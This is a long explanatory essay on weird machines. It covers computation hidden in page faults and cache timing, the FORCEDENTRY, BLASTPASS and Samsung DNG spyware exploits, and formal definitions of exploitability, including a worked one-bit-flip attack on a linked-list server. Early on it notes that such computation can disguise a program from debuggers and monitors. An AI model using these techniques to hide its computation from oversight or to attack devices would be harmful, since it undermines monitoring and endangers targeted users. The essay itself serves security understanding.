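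One instruction of this kind is enough to subtract 3 from 5. Put 5 in cell X and 3 in cell Y, and use two copies of the instruction:

1. Subtract one from Y and go to step 2, or stop if Y is already zero.
2. Subtract one from X and go back to step 1.

X and Y become 4 and 2, then 3 and 1, then 2 and 0. Step 1 now finds a zero and stops, and X holds the answer, 2. Bangert and colleagues proved that their instruction can simulate another one-instruction computer already known to be universal. They also wrote a compiler for it and ran the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. Each cell took 31 of the fault-driven instructions, and ordinary code only drew the picture after each generation. The compiler wasted memory and could handle only a few thousand instructions.

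Intel had anticipated that faults might loop by accident, so before the processor enters a task, it checks a marker that shows whether the task is already busy. This is enough to stop accidental loops, but the marker is stored in memory, and the fault mechanism writes to memory. Bangert and colleagues therefore designed a loop in which each step overwrites the marker to clear it.

The researchers say they found neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. Every table entry is well formed and uses only documented features. On a normal computer, only the core of the operating system can change these tables, so anyone able to build the machine already controls the computer and gains no extra authority from it.

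This technique makes the computation hard to see. People who analyse whether a system is trustworthy usually assume that the instructions it executes account for everything it computes, but here they account for none of it. No emulator or tracing tool that the researchers tried reproduced all of the hardware behaviour they relied on. *Computing with traps*, the page that accompanies their code, suggests using the machine to disguise what a program does, because it would break many debuggers. A monitor can record one level of a system perfectly and still entirely miss a computation that happens at another level.

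### Logic gates made from cache timing

A related construction uses the features that make processors fast. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read much more quickly than main memory. A program can't normally look inside the cache, but it can measure how long an item takes to arrive. An item can therefore represent a 1 if it is in the cache and a 0 if it isn't. This bit is not in any register or memory location that a debugger would show. Reading the bit leaves it at 1, whatever it was before, because fetching an item puts it in the cache.

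Gates are possible because processors work ahead. When a processor reaches a branch before it has the data to decide which way to go, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but anything it fetched stays in the cache. Suppose that during this discarded work it has to fetch item A, then B, then C, and can't start on one until the previous one has arrived. If A and B are both in the cache, it fetches C before it cancels the work. If either has to come from main memory, it cancels the work before it gets to C. C is therefore cached only if A and B were already there, which makes the sequence an AND gate.

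Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, exploits the same leftovers. The attacker makes the processor predict wrongly so that the discarded work touches secret data, then infers the data from cache timing. *ExSpectre*, a 2019 paper on Dartmouth College's weird machines reading list, describes how to hide malicious software in the discarded work. *Computing with Time: Microarchitectural Weird Machines*, by Thomas Benjamin and colleagues, goes further and uses these effects as a general-purpose computer.

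Such a computer is less reliable than the page-fault machine. Other programs share the cache and may push an item out at the wrong moment, so a gate sometimes gives the wrong answer. If each gate were right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 gates would be entirely right only about 37% of the time. A long computation therefore needs extremely reliable gates, or many repetitions and a way to choose between the answers.

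*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary published alongside the paper in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that more than 50 families of behaviour like Spectre and the related Meltdown are now known. They affect all modern high-performance processors, though people once took Spectre and Meltdown for oddities of x86 chips. According to the commentary, there is no obvious way to suppress the new machines without giving up the complexity that makes processors fast. It also argues that a programmer's mistake is only one of many ways into a weird machine, so attackers will find another when someone fixes the mistake.

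The claim that repairs are futile is persuasive for caches, because the gate depends on the difference in speed that caches exist to provide. It is much less convincing for software in general. The commentary supports it with a list of successful exploits, which shows only that many systems contain weird machines. A repair is futile only if another route exists, and someone has to find that route in each case.

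### Exploits as proofs

Bratus and colleagues see the same method behind all such work. The researcher looks for places where input can change the target's internal state, reduces each effect to a small, reliable operation, and combines the operations into a program. For example, a program's memory manager keeps a list of free blocks, and each block records the location of its neighbours. If an attacker has overwritten those records, the manager will copy a value the attacker chose to a place the attacker chose when it updates the list. The attacker can therefore use the list-updating routine as an instruction for writing to memory.

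According to Bratus and colleagues, the most valued part of a good article on hacking is usually its account of these operations, and the attack is almost an afterthought. They compare such articles to mathematics as mathematicians practise it, where colleagues check an argument and borrow its tricks instead of reading a long formal derivation. Dartmouth College uses the mathematical term "proof by construction" for an exploit, because it both describes the weird machine and proves that it exists.

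An exploit is the counterpart of a correctness proof like the one for seL4, which shows that for every input, the program does only what its specification allows. An exploit needs only one input that makes the program do something else, so it can be convincing evidence that the specification can be violated while revealing little about how the program handles other inputs.

An exploit also tests the whole system as it runs, including its libraries, operating system and hardware, and their bugs. Bratus and colleagues point out that a secure server is hardly trustworthy if it relies on a faulty library to read its input. But the proof applies to only one combination of parts, and the exploit may stop working when any of them changes. They also accept as proof an exploit that succeeds only with a known probability, so machines made of unreliable gates can qualify.

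A successful exploit doesn't prove that a program's parts can perform arbitrary computation, because an attacker may need only one particular calculation. Bratus and colleagues count even a crash among the unforeseen computations an attacker can cause. Shacham, like Bangert and colleagues, had to argue separately that the available operations were enough for arbitrary computation.

### FORCEDENTRY

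By 2021, someone outside a laboratory had also built an entire computer inside a target. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that tracks spyware, found the exploit while examining a Saudi activist's phone and named it FORCEDENTRY. The phone was infected with Pegasus, spyware made by the company NSO Group. Citizen Lab concluded that NSO had used the exploit to infect the latest Apple devices since at least February 2021.

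Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, analyzed the exploit with technical help from Apple. They called it one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. NSO sells its tools to governments that can't develop their own. Beer and Groß list earlier reports linking Pegasus to the hacking of a *New York Times* journalist and of human rights defenders in Morocco and Bahrain.

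The victim didn't have to click on anything. Apple wanted animated GIFs in iMessage to repeat forever, so its software processed each one before the message appeared. The software decoded the image and drew a new one, though Beer and Groß think the programmers probably meant it only to copy the file and change one setting. The library it used works out a file's format from its contents and ignores its name, so a file whose name ended in .gif could reach any of more than 20 decoders. NSO sent a PDF, which can contain images in the JBIG2 format.

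JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s and compresses black-and-white scans of documents. The encoder looks for shapes that recur on a page, such as the letter e, stores one copy of each and records where to draw it. Two scanned e's are rarely identical, so it can also store a mask of the pixels that differ. The decoder recovers the original letter by combining the shared e with the mask using XOR, which flips the pixels marked in the mask. JBIG2 also allows AND, OR and XNOR for this step. The decoder runs the drawing commands in order, and a command can use what earlier ones drew.

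XOR with 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it works as NOT. AND followed by NOT is NAND, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit. XOR and AND can also add two one-digit binary numbers, with XOR giving the digit and AND giving the carry. For 1 + 1, the digit is 0 and the carry is 1, which makes 10, the binary form of 2. An adder for longer numbers repeats this for each digit and passes the carries along.

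NSO applied the operations to single bits instead of whole letters. Its engineers used over 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers to hold numbers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator.

NSO needed the JBIG2 computer to work out where to write in the phone's memory. It had found a way to change memory outside the image, but the locations of things in memory vary, so the attack had to calculate them while it was running. An attacker in a web browser can do this with JavaScript, but a decoder that reads an image once from beginning to end has no built-in programming language. The JBIG2 computer searched memory and did the arithmetic, then ran the opening steps of the next attack, which broke out of the restricted process where the image was decoded.

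Beer and Groß describe JBIG2 as Turing-complete and this computer as equivalent in power to JavaScript, though slower. This slightly overstates its power, because by their description the decoder makes one pass through a finite list of commands and so always finishes. A loop that runs a thousand times has to appear in the file as a thousand copies of its instructions. This limit made no practical difference to NSO, whose task was bounded and fit in the file.

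### What the format supplied and what the error supplied

An ordinary programming mistake made it possible to write outside the image. The decoder adds up the shapes it will need, using a counter that can reach only about four billion. NSO's file pushed the total past that limit, and the counter wrapped round to a small number. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. NSO had arranged the phone's memory so that this overwrote the recorded height of the page, which made the decoder treat a huge area of memory as part of the drawing.

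| What the attack needed | What supplied it |
|---|---|
| A way to reach the decoder | iMessage's automatic handling of GIFs |
| Logic operations | JBIG2's four operators |
| An order of steps | JBIG2's list of drawing commands |
| Access to memory outside the page | The counter error |

The format's operators supplied most of the exploit's ability to compute, and the error let it reach memory beyond the pixels of its own page. The same logic could in principle have run without the error, but it could only have produced a black-and-white picture. NSO could still have corrupted some memory without the operators, but it would have needed another way to calculate where to write.

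Apple corrected the error on 13 September 2021, after Citizen Lab had passed on the exploit, and then restricted what the image-decoding code could access. A week later, iOS 15.0 moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, a more tightly restricted process, and in October Apple reduced the number of formats that the old process could reach on phones still running iOS 14. Apple left JBIG2's four operators in place, which the format needs to compress scans. In November the United States government restricted American companies from doing business with NSO.

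### The exploits that followed

BLASTPASS, a later NSO exploit for the iPhone, attacked an image decoder without building a computer as FORCEDENTRY had. Citizen Lab found it in September 2023 on the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation based in Washington. It used an error in the decoder for WebP, a newer image format that, like JBIG2, can apply a series of operations to its pixels. Ian Beer, one of the two analysts, had expected BLASTPASS to build a computer too, but reports in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) that he was completely wrong.

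He wrote a program to read every bit of the compressed image and found that the image was only 1,052 bytes long. Almost all of it consisted of the tables that triggered the error. The image could do little else, because the decoder detected that the tables were invalid and stopped reading, though only after they had damaged memory. NSO put the rest of the attack elsewhere. About 5.5 megabytes of metadata, in a field meant for the camera manufacturer's notes, arranged the phone's memory in advance. A second image in the same message then wrote over part of the damaged area. The metadata also contained a prepared program in a form that Apple's own software could evaluate, so NSO did not need to build a computer out of pixels.

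BLASTPASS still used the phone's existing parts in ways that nobody intended, but it would have worked even if the file format had contained no operations useful to an attacker. It shows that an unplanned computer inside a file format is only one of several ways to finish an attack, and that a skilled attacker will choose whichever is easiest.

The best-documented recent case is closer to FORCEDENTRY. Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded six suspicious images to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software. The file names suggested that several had arrived through WhatsApp. Google Project Zero (2025) found that the six images targeted a library that Samsung phones use to read DNG, a format for unprocessed photographs.

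A DNG file can list operations for the decoder to perform, so the camera can leave jobs such as correcting lens distortion for later. An ordinary photograph has a handful of these operations, but the image that Project Zero analysed in detail had more than 25,000. Most were unrecognised entries that the decoder skips, and the attackers included them to fill memory in a predictable pattern. They carried out the attack itself with only three kinds of operation, which crop the image, add a constant to a column of pixels, and replace each value according to a lookup table.

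The error was in the operation that adds a constant to a colour layer. The operation takes the layer's number, and the decoder did not check that the image had a layer with that number. The image had only three layers, so by giving a much higher number, the attackers could add a value of their choice to memory outside the image. They used this to increase the image's recorded size, which let the other operations work on memory outside the image too.

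The lookup tables provided a conditional, since a table that assigns each value a replacement acts as a series of if-then rules. The attackers didn't know which version of Samsung's library a phone would have, so their tables covered seven versions. The lookup read a value that differed between versions and replaced it with the one that version required. In the last stage, the attackers ran their own command by chaining fragments of the library's existing code. This method is closely related to Shacham's technique, but it links the fragments with jumps instead of returns.

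Project Zero calls the result a weird machine provided by the DNG specification and its implementation. It does not claim that the machine is universal, and the attack didn't need it to be. How much harm the attackers could do depended on what the affected process was allowed to read. That process scans the phone's pictures for Samsung's AI features, so taking it over gave them access to every image and video in the phone's media store.

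Samsung fixed the error in April 2025 by correcting a sum and adding the missing check. Without that check, attackers could use a set of photographic corrections to take control of a process. The fix left the operations themselves in place, as with JBIG2. Project Zero considered the bug shallow enough that manual review or automated testing could have found it.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered and named LANDFALL, the spyware that these images delivered. The team found the files in mid-2025 while looking for samples of an attack on iPhones. Apple had just fixed a flaw in its own handling of DNG images that attackers had reportedly used, but a flaw in a decoder is not evidence that anyone computed with the format's operations. According to ThaiCERT's *"Landfall" Spyware Targets Samsung Users via Zero-Day Vulnerability*, the targets were mainly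 in the Middle East and included people in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco.

Unit 42 thought the attack might have needed no action from the victim, but Project Zero noted that WhatsApp isn't meant to download images from untrusted contacts automatically. The target would therefore have had to tap the picture unless the attackers had a way to bypass this restriction, and Project Zero found no evidence of a bypass.

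### What captured exploits leave out

Attacks found in use show that an accidental computer can work under practical constraints, which laboratory constructions can't show. The Magic machine proved that a computer was possible, but its builders could choose the starting position and take as long as they liked. NSO's computer had to run inside a stranger's phone, from a message the owner might never see, and do something NSO's customers would pay for. FORCEDENTRY, the attack that used it, shows that a well-funded team can program a format that has no programming language. It doesn't show how much time or money the team spent, or whether a less capable team could have done it.

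Captured exploits are also a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. Citizen Lab recovered FORCEDENTRY from a phone that was already infected, so that sample had worked. The later cases show traces of failure. Beer received crash logs from unsuccessful BLASTPASS attempts, including some from November 2023, two months after Apple had fixed the error. He had trouble reproducing the attack because it seemed to work on only a narrow range of iOS versions, and he reproduced most of it only after a colleague lent him a phone with the same version as the victim's. Two of the Samsung images, possibly sent to the same person, arrived on the same day and targeted different ways of managing memory, one of them used by newer versions of Android. The attackers may have been unsure which version the phone had.

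These cases can't give us a rate, because nobody outside the companies that make the spyware knows how many attempts there were. Nor do we know how many projects were abandoned, including formats that someone studied for months without managing to build anything. The missing cases include both failures and successes that nobody caught, so counting them could move an estimate in either direction.

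Which cases get published also depends on where researchers look. In *The DNG Weird Machine*, a conference talk about the Samsung attack, Sevens notes that image-based exploits for iPhones have had far more public analysis than those for Android. Project Zero does not think the difference is due to an absence of Android exploits.

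## A formal account of when a program can be exploited

Showing that a program is safe means ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, and that requires a definition of an attack. Exploit writers had long worked without a formal one. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) lists some of the informal definitions in use, such as "Magic" and "I recognize an exploit when I see it".

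Dullien's 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* replaced earlier informal accounts with formal definitions and applied them to two versions of a small server. The versions do the same job and differ only in how they arrange their data. An attacker who can change one bit in memory can reliably get a secret out of one version but almost never out of the other.

### The machine the programmer wanted

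Whether a program has a fault depends on what its author wanted it to do. Dullien therefore starts with the machine the author had in mind, which he calls the intended finite-state machine. It can be finite because a real computer's memory is, and it has seven parts:

θ = (Q, i, F, Σ, Δ, δ, σ)

Q is the machine's set of states, i is its starting state, and F is the set of states in which it stops. Σ is the set of possible inputs and Δ is the set of possible outputs. For each state and input, δ gives the next state and σ gives the output. By definition, the intended machine has no bugs.

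The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that makes the computer imitate this machine. Dullien calls the program an emulator. Programming is then a form of simulation, much like building a Turing machine out of Magic cards.

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of nonzero 32-bit numbers, each pair made up of a password and a secret. When a user sends a pair with a new password, the server stores it. If the password is already stored, the server outputs the secret stored with it and deletes that pair. A user can therefore retrieve a secret by sending its password with any nonzero number. The server outputs 0 if it is full or if either number is zero. Its intended machine has one state for every possible collection of up to 5,000 pairs.

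Many faults have nothing to do with security, so the specification also needs a security property, a statement about inputs and outputs that must always hold. Here, the property is that nobody can do better than guessing at a password they don't know. Dullien defines this precisely with a game borrowed from cryptography. The attacker sends some requests, the defender stores a random password and secret, and the attacker sends more requests. The attacker wins if the defender's secret appears in the output. With n requests in total, the chance of winning must be at most n/2³². For 1,000 requests, that is about 1 in 4.3 million.

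### Sane, transitory and weird states

The server runs on an imaginary computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, so its memory alone has 2²⁰⁹⁷¹⁵² possible configurations. Dullien sorts the computer's states by how they relate to the intended machine.

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Many sane states can represent the same intended state. If the server keeps its pairs in 5,000 numbered slots and currently has two pairs, they can be in any two slots, so about 25 million arrangements represent the same intended state. Dullien writes this as a mapping γ from each intended state to the set of computer states that can represent it.

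A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step. For example, the server writes a new password into its slot before it writes the secret, so the slot briefly contains the new password and an old secret. A state counts as transitory only if it leads to the intended next state whatever input arrives, and does so before the computer outputs anything, so nobody outside can tell that it occurred.

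Every other state is a weird state. Programming errors are probably the most common way into one, but a hardware fault that flips a bit in memory or a damaged file on a disk can have the same effect.

### How input becomes a program

A programmer thinks of the code as the program and the input as data. An attacker can't change the code but can choose the input, so for the attacker each input is an instruction that the code carries out on the contents of memory. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The attacker's view is of little use while the computer remains in sane states, because the inputs can only move it between states the designer allowed.

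Dullien defines the weird machine as the computer that results when code applies steps meant for sane states to a weird state. It starts in the weird state the attacker reached, and its instructions are further inputs. The weird machine stops if the computer returns to a sane or transitory state, and the intended machine then resumes. It is hard to predict what the attacker can compute or how many states they can reach.

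Dullien divides exploitation into setup, instantiation and programming. The attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird state, and then sends inputs that violate a security property. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that causes such a violation. This definition is narrower than that of Bratus and colleagues, who count any unforeseen computation as an exploit, even a crash. For Dullien, a crash is an exploit only if the specification required the program to keep running.

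### A secret lost to one flipped bit

The attacker in Dullien's example can stop the server at any moment and, once only, flip any bit in memory outside the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Few real attackers have this much control. Dullien chose a strong attacker because a program that is safe from a strong attacker is also safe from weaker ones.

One version of the server uses linked lists. It divides memory into entries of three neighbouring cells, which contain a password, its secret and the address of the next entry. The server looks up a password by following these addresses until it finds a match. A separate list connects the free entries, so the server can find room for a new password and secret without searching.

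The attacker stores three pairs, and the defender's pair goes into the next free entry. The attacker then retrieves two of their own pairs and stores two new ones in the same places. As a result, one of the attacker's entries links to another that is right beside the defender's. All of this is ordinary use, and the server is still in a sane state. If we number the cells from 0, the important ones are these:

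| Cell | Contents | Role in the real entry | Role in the false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | None |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Link | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password | Link |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Secret | None |

The link to the attacker's entry is 6, or 110 in binary. The attacker flips its last bit, which makes it 111, or 7. The server now treats cells 7, 8 and 9 as an entry, and the attacker needs only two more requests:

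1. The attacker sends the number in cell 7, their own secret, as a password. The server finds it in the false entry and outputs the contents of cell 8. It then returns the three cells to the free list by writing the address of the next free entry, 12, into cell 9. This overwrites the defender's password.
2. The attacker sends 12 as a password. The defender's real entry still begins at cell 9, so its password is now 12, and the server outputs the defender's secret.

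In this weird state, a request to retrieve a pair acts as an instruction to print one cell and overwrite the next. The attacker knows the number will be 12 because they can count the entries. The whole attack takes nine requests. On a correct server, nine requests would give the attacker about a 1 in 480 million chance of success.

These steps work if the list runs from the oldest entry to the newest. The program printed in the preprint adds new entries at the front and never unlinks an entry after retrieval, so it isn't quite the server that Dullien specifies. The conclusion still holds with the order reversed, because the attacker can flip a bit in the defender's own link and continue in the same way.

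### Why the flat array resists the same attacker

The other version keeps 5,000 slots in a row, without links, and searches them in order. Each slot has one cell for a password and one for its secret. To show that this version is safe, Dullien argues that an attacker without the bit flip could imitate one who has it by sending some extra requests, so the flip gives an attacker no more than those requests would.

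| Effect of the flip | How to get the same result without it |
|---|---|
| One bit of a password changes | Retrieve the pair and store it under the changed password |
| One bit of a secret changes | Retrieve the pair and store it with the changed secret |
| A password becomes zero, which empties the slot | Retrieve the pair |
| Two passwords become identical | Ask for each pair under its original password |
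| A secret becomes zero | Send a request that contains a zero, which also produces the output 0 |

The imitator can't retrieve the defender's pair, but in that case the flip doesn't help either, because someone who doesn't know a password also doesn't know what it becomes when one bit changes.

Two identical passwords or a secret of zero put the server in a weird state, because the intended machine allows neither. The attacker gains nothing from either, since the server gives out a secret that the attacker could have asked for anyway, or a zero, and eventually returns to a sane state.

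The imitator needs the extra requests because the server always puts a new pair in the first empty slot. To change a pair in a particular slot, the imitator may have to fill as many as 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and empty them afterwards. That takes at most 9,998 requests, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000.

### Gaps in the proof

Dullien states two lemmas without proof and says readers can easily check them against the code. One describes the server's transitory states, and the other lists the effects in the table above. That list leaves out flips in empty slots, which Dullien had covered in his earlier talk. If a flip puts a number in an empty slot's password cell, the attacker can make the server output a zero. If the flip changes the secret cell instead, the server will overwrite that cell when it next uses the slot.

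But the talk assumes that both cells of an empty slot contain zero, and the program in the preprint clears only the password. A flip in the password cell can therefore make an old secret retrievable with a password the attacker has just chosen. This doesn't help the attacker in Dullien's game, where only the attacker retrieves anything and so has already seen every leftover secret. On a server with other users, it would reveal a secret that one of them had already retrieved. Clearing both cells would fix this.

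The preprint's last step is also wrong for short attacks. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an attacker who sends n requests and flips a bit wins with a chance greater than n/2³¹, twice the guessing rate. The imitator then has the same chance but may need n + 10,000 requests, and the security property limits that chance to (n + 10,000)/2³². These conflict only if n is at least 10,000. With 1,000 requests, the assumed chance is above 0.47 in a million and the limit is 2.6 in a million, so both can be true. The preprint gets its contradiction by giving the imitator a chance above (n + 10,000)/2³¹, which doesn't follow from the assumption.

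If the lemmas are repaired, the argument does support a slightly weaker claim:

chance of winning with the flip ≤ (n + 10,000)/2³²

The flip can therefore add at most 10,000/2³², or about 2.3 in a million, to the chance of winning. That limit is far more than nine guesses would give, but nobody has described an attack that reaches it. An attacker gets the secret from the linked-list server every time, so the two versions still contrast after the correction. However, the proof covers only one flipped bit and doesn't show what an attacker could do with two.

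### Why the choice of data structure matters

Some arithmetic on the example suggests that the array does so much better because it has few weird states for an attacker to enter. If someone filled all 5,000 slots with random numbers, the result would almost always be a sane state, because users could have stored any collection of different passwords. The main exception is when two passwords happen to match, which has a chance of about 0.3%.

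A link is much more fragile. It has to contain the address of one of about 5,000 entries, so a random 32-bit number has less than a 1 in 800,000 chance of being a valid link. Almost any damage to a link makes the server write to the wrong cells and read them as passwords and secrets.

Dullien suspects that this is a general problem with cells that refer to other cells, though he leaves it as an open question. He also asks which data structures can be made resistant to corruption and how much slower that would make them. The array can already be slower than the linked list, because the server may have to search all 5,000 slots to find that a password is new, even when only a few are in use. A programmer would normally choose between the two based on speed, without expecting the choice to affect security.

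### Why Turing completeness is the wrong test

Security researchers often show how powerful an attack technique is by proving it Turing-complete, as Shacham and colleagues did for return-oriented programming. Dullien calls this a misuse of the term in his talk. His counterexample is a two-counter machine, which stores two numbers and can add one to either, subtract one, or check for zero. It is Turing-complete if the numbers can grow without limit. A server could let strangers run any program on this machine without giving them access to anyone's secrets.

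The linked-list attack shows that an exploit can work without general computation. After the flip, the attacker sends two requests, with no loops or branches, and gets the secret. Dullien's test is whether an attacker can violate a stated security property, so it makes no difference to the defender whether the weird machine could also compute prime numbers.

He grants that Turing-complete computation *on arbitrary memory* is dangerous, because it could put the computer into any state. But much of that danger comes from access to the memory, which is a matter of authority. FORCEDENTRY fits this account, since NSO's logic gates could only draw a picture until the counter error gave them access to the rest of the phone's memory.

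The example also shows that control-flow integrity, a popular defence, can fail. This defence keeps a program's instructions in an order that the programmer planned, which blocks attacks that jump to unexpected pieces of code. The linked-list server executes its instructions in a planned order throughout the attack but still reveals the secret. Dullien thinks attackers hijack the order of instructions mainly for convenience, because doing so lets them stop programming an awkward weird machine and use the ordinary processor instead.

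A program is unexploitable, in Dullien's sense, if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads harmlessly back to a sane one. A correctness proof shows that no input can lead the program into a weird state, but the proof normally holds only if the hardware works. A correct program may therefore be exploitable after a hardware fault, as a correct linked-list server would be. The best-known real case is Rowhammer, a defect in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in memory it has no permission to change. Many experts thought such random flips were useless to attackers until Dullien and a colleague used them to take control of an operating system in 2015.

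### Exploits as failures of translation

Dullien's definitions require an intended machine, which programmers rarely write down and which nobody has for a neural network. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) starts from the program's source code instead. A compiler translates source code into a lower-level language that the computer can run, and this language may lack some of the source language's rules. An exploit does something to the translated program that nobody could have done to the original.

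Let V be the program, V↓ its translation, and A whatever the attacker connects to the translation, such as another program or some input. Then A is an exploit if connecting it to V↓ produces behaviour that no C in the source language can produce when connected to V. The weird machine is the set of behaviours that exploits can produce.

Suppose a program asks for a whole number and looks up the user with that number. The translated version accepts any text and pastes it into a command for the database. If the text includes a condition that is always true, the database returns every user's record. No whole number could make it do that, so the text is an exploit.

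The definition can also show whether a repair is complete. Paykin and colleagues use a toy language that has only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and translate it into one that also has negative numbers. A program that outputs x then has a weird machine consisting of all the negative numbers. An obvious repair is to output x only if it is at least zero. This stops the negative numbers but leaves one weird behaviour, because the translated program can now output nothing, which the original never does. If the repaired program instead outputs 0 when x is negative, the weird machine is empty.

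This approach covers side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing. Dullien (2018) excludes them in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability*, a talk based on his paper. Paykin and colleagues give the example of a program that compares a guess with a password letter by letter and stops at the first difference, so a guess with more correct letters at the start takes longer to reject. If the password has eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure the time needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, compared with up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, without timing information. The source language does not represent time, so no program in it could find the password that quickly.

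### Where the definitions disagree

Paykin and colleagues object that Dullien's definition misses unintended moves between sane states. Suppose a fault takes a program straight from "logged out" to "logged in". Both states are sane, so the program never enters a weird state, and by Dullien's definition no exploitation has occurred, even though a stranger is now logged in. This gap in the definition doesn't affect his proof about the array, because several of the flips he considers lead from one sane state to another, and he checks them against the security property anyway.

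They also say that earlier accounts, including Dullien's, treat harmless oddities as exploits. Their example is a C program that reads two neighbouring numbers as one. The C standard doesn't define the result, but a valid program could have produced the same output. This criticism is less convincing, because Dullien requires a violated security property as well as a weird state.

Paykin and colleagues' definition is broader than Dullien's in other ways. If the source language has unlimited memory, making the translated program run out of memory counts as an exploit. On the flat-array server, an attacker who makes two passwords identical can use the same password twice in a row and get a secret each time. The intended machine would never do that, so Paykin and colleagues would call it an exploit, although Dullien considers it harmless.

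In one case their definition seems too narrow. They describe a program with its password written into the source code, and an attack that makes an error message print the password. By their definition this isn't an exploit, because someone writing in the source language could have known the password by chance and printed the same message. The same attack would be an exploit if the program read its password from a protected file. They considered a stricter definition that would count both attacks as exploits, but after some debate they decided against it because it would also count the harmless C program as exploitable.

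The two definitions differ in how they determine what must not happen. Dullien's requires someone to write a security property, and anything they forget to mention is allowed. Paykin and colleagues use the source program's behaviour as the standard, so nobody has to write a separate property, but a source program that is already insecure passes, such as their example of one that stores its users' passwords unencrypted.

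Their definition connects weird machines to an established field. In *Exploits as Insecure Compilation*, Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2020) describe a compiler as secure if it introduces no exploits. Their 2019 paper proved that this is equivalent to a condition researchers already used, which requires that any guarantee that holds for a source program, whatever the program is connected to, still holds after translation. Chong (2024) now teaches that condition alongside weird machines in *Language-Based Security*.

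### An earlier account, based on proofs

In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) had already looked at programs that come with a proof of their own safety. Necula proposed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient's computer can check the proof quickly, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier.

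A proof of this kind applies to a model of the computer, and the model may leave something out. For example, a proof might assume that numbers can grow without limit, while on the real machine they wrap round to zero, as NSO's counter did. Vanegue examines attacks that exploit the safety policy, the model of memory, the model of the machine, or the logic itself. He uses weird machines to describe the "shadow execution" that a proof doesn't rule out.

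Dullien borrowed Vanegue's idea of two finite-state machines that send each other inputs, and made them the attacker and server in his game. Vanegue mainly studies programs that execute instructions in an unexpected order, whereas Dullien's attack never changes the order. But they agree that a valid proof can still fail to protect the computer, because the proof is about a model of the machine and the attacker is dealing with the real one.

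### From toy programs to real software

None of these definitions comes with a demonstration on everyday software. Dullien's servers are programs of 45 and 66 lines for an imaginary computer. Paykin and colleagues work through short fragments of code and a chain of four toy languages. They prove that an exploit found at one stage of translation can carry over to the whole chain, but only if the other stages translate correctly and meet some further conditions. This would help with real compilers that meet these conditions.

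In 2018, the security company Trail of Bits wanted to find weird machines automatically in browsers, operating systems and messaging apps. Its *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* named scale as the first obstacle and reported that the tools to do this didn't yet exist. The company planned to compare what a piece of code is meant to accept with what it actually accepts. For example, a function that adds an item to a list is meant to receive list items, but once compiled it accepts the address of almost any eight bytes of memory. Checking the type of each item would close that gap.

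Trail of Bits also wanted its tools to look for Turing-complete fragments of code. By Dullien's argument, such a search could miss the most dangerous fragments, since his linked-list attack doesn't require Turing completeness. It could also produce many false alarms.

Researchers have continued to work on the theory, including Vanegue in *Adversarial Logic* (2022). But Dartmouth College lists that work, Dullien's 2017 paper and the 2019 paper by Paykin and colleagues under the heading "Beginnings of formalism". Even the proof for the array server required several pages, two unproved lemmas and an exact specification of what the server should do. A phone's image decoder is far larger and has many links between memory cells, and its programmers may never have written down what it must not do.

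## Systems kept deliberately limited, and how well the limits held

Most engineers who want software to do only its intended job restrict the language of its input, check each program before it runs, or let programs compute freely but restrict what they can access. They do this without defining the software's weird states. Engineers have used all three methods for years, so there is a record of how the methods failed and what drawbacks they had.

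### The rule of least power

The best-known argument for weak languages comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advise people publishing on the web to choose the least powerful language that suits their purpose.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn were mainly concerned with reuse. If a weather service publishes its readings as plain data, anyone can write a program to average or plot them. If it publishes a Java program that displays the weather, a search engine generally has to run the program to find out what it is about. Security was a secondary benefit, since faults are easier to find in a language that is easier to analyse. They also warned against limiting a language too much, because people who need more than it offers will write clumsy workarounds that are hard to follow.

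*The Rule of Least Power* named HTML and CSS as technologies designed with least power in mind and described CSS as easy to analyse. Twenty years later, Rebane ran an imitation of an Intel processor in CSS. The standard itself had loosened the limit by adding conditionals and functions, presumably because page authors found them useful; no attacker had broken it. A weak language stays weak only while its maintainers keep turning down useful features. SVG, the line-drawing format, nearly gained the ability to open network connections, which an abandoned draft of version 1.2 would have allowed, according to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*.

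### Checking the whole input first

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, applies a similar idea to the files and messages that a program reads. In this theory, a language is a set of valid strings. A machine with a fixed number of states can check that a date has the form 2026-10-07, so the set of such dates is a regular language. No such machine can check that brackets match when they can nest to any depth, because it would have to keep count of how many are still open. A machine that also has a stack, a pile where it can add or remove only the top item, can check them. Such machines recognise the context-free languages.

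Researchers at Dartmouth College advise people who design formats to keep them simple enough for a limited machine to parse, because such parsers are the easiest to generate automatically and get right. With a richer format, there may be no general method for telling valid input from invalid. Two programs may also interpret the same message differently, and beyond a certain level of complexity no general method can check that they agree. The FORCEDENTRY exploit took advantage of such a mismatch, in which iMessage handled a file as a GIF but the decoding library read it as a PDF.

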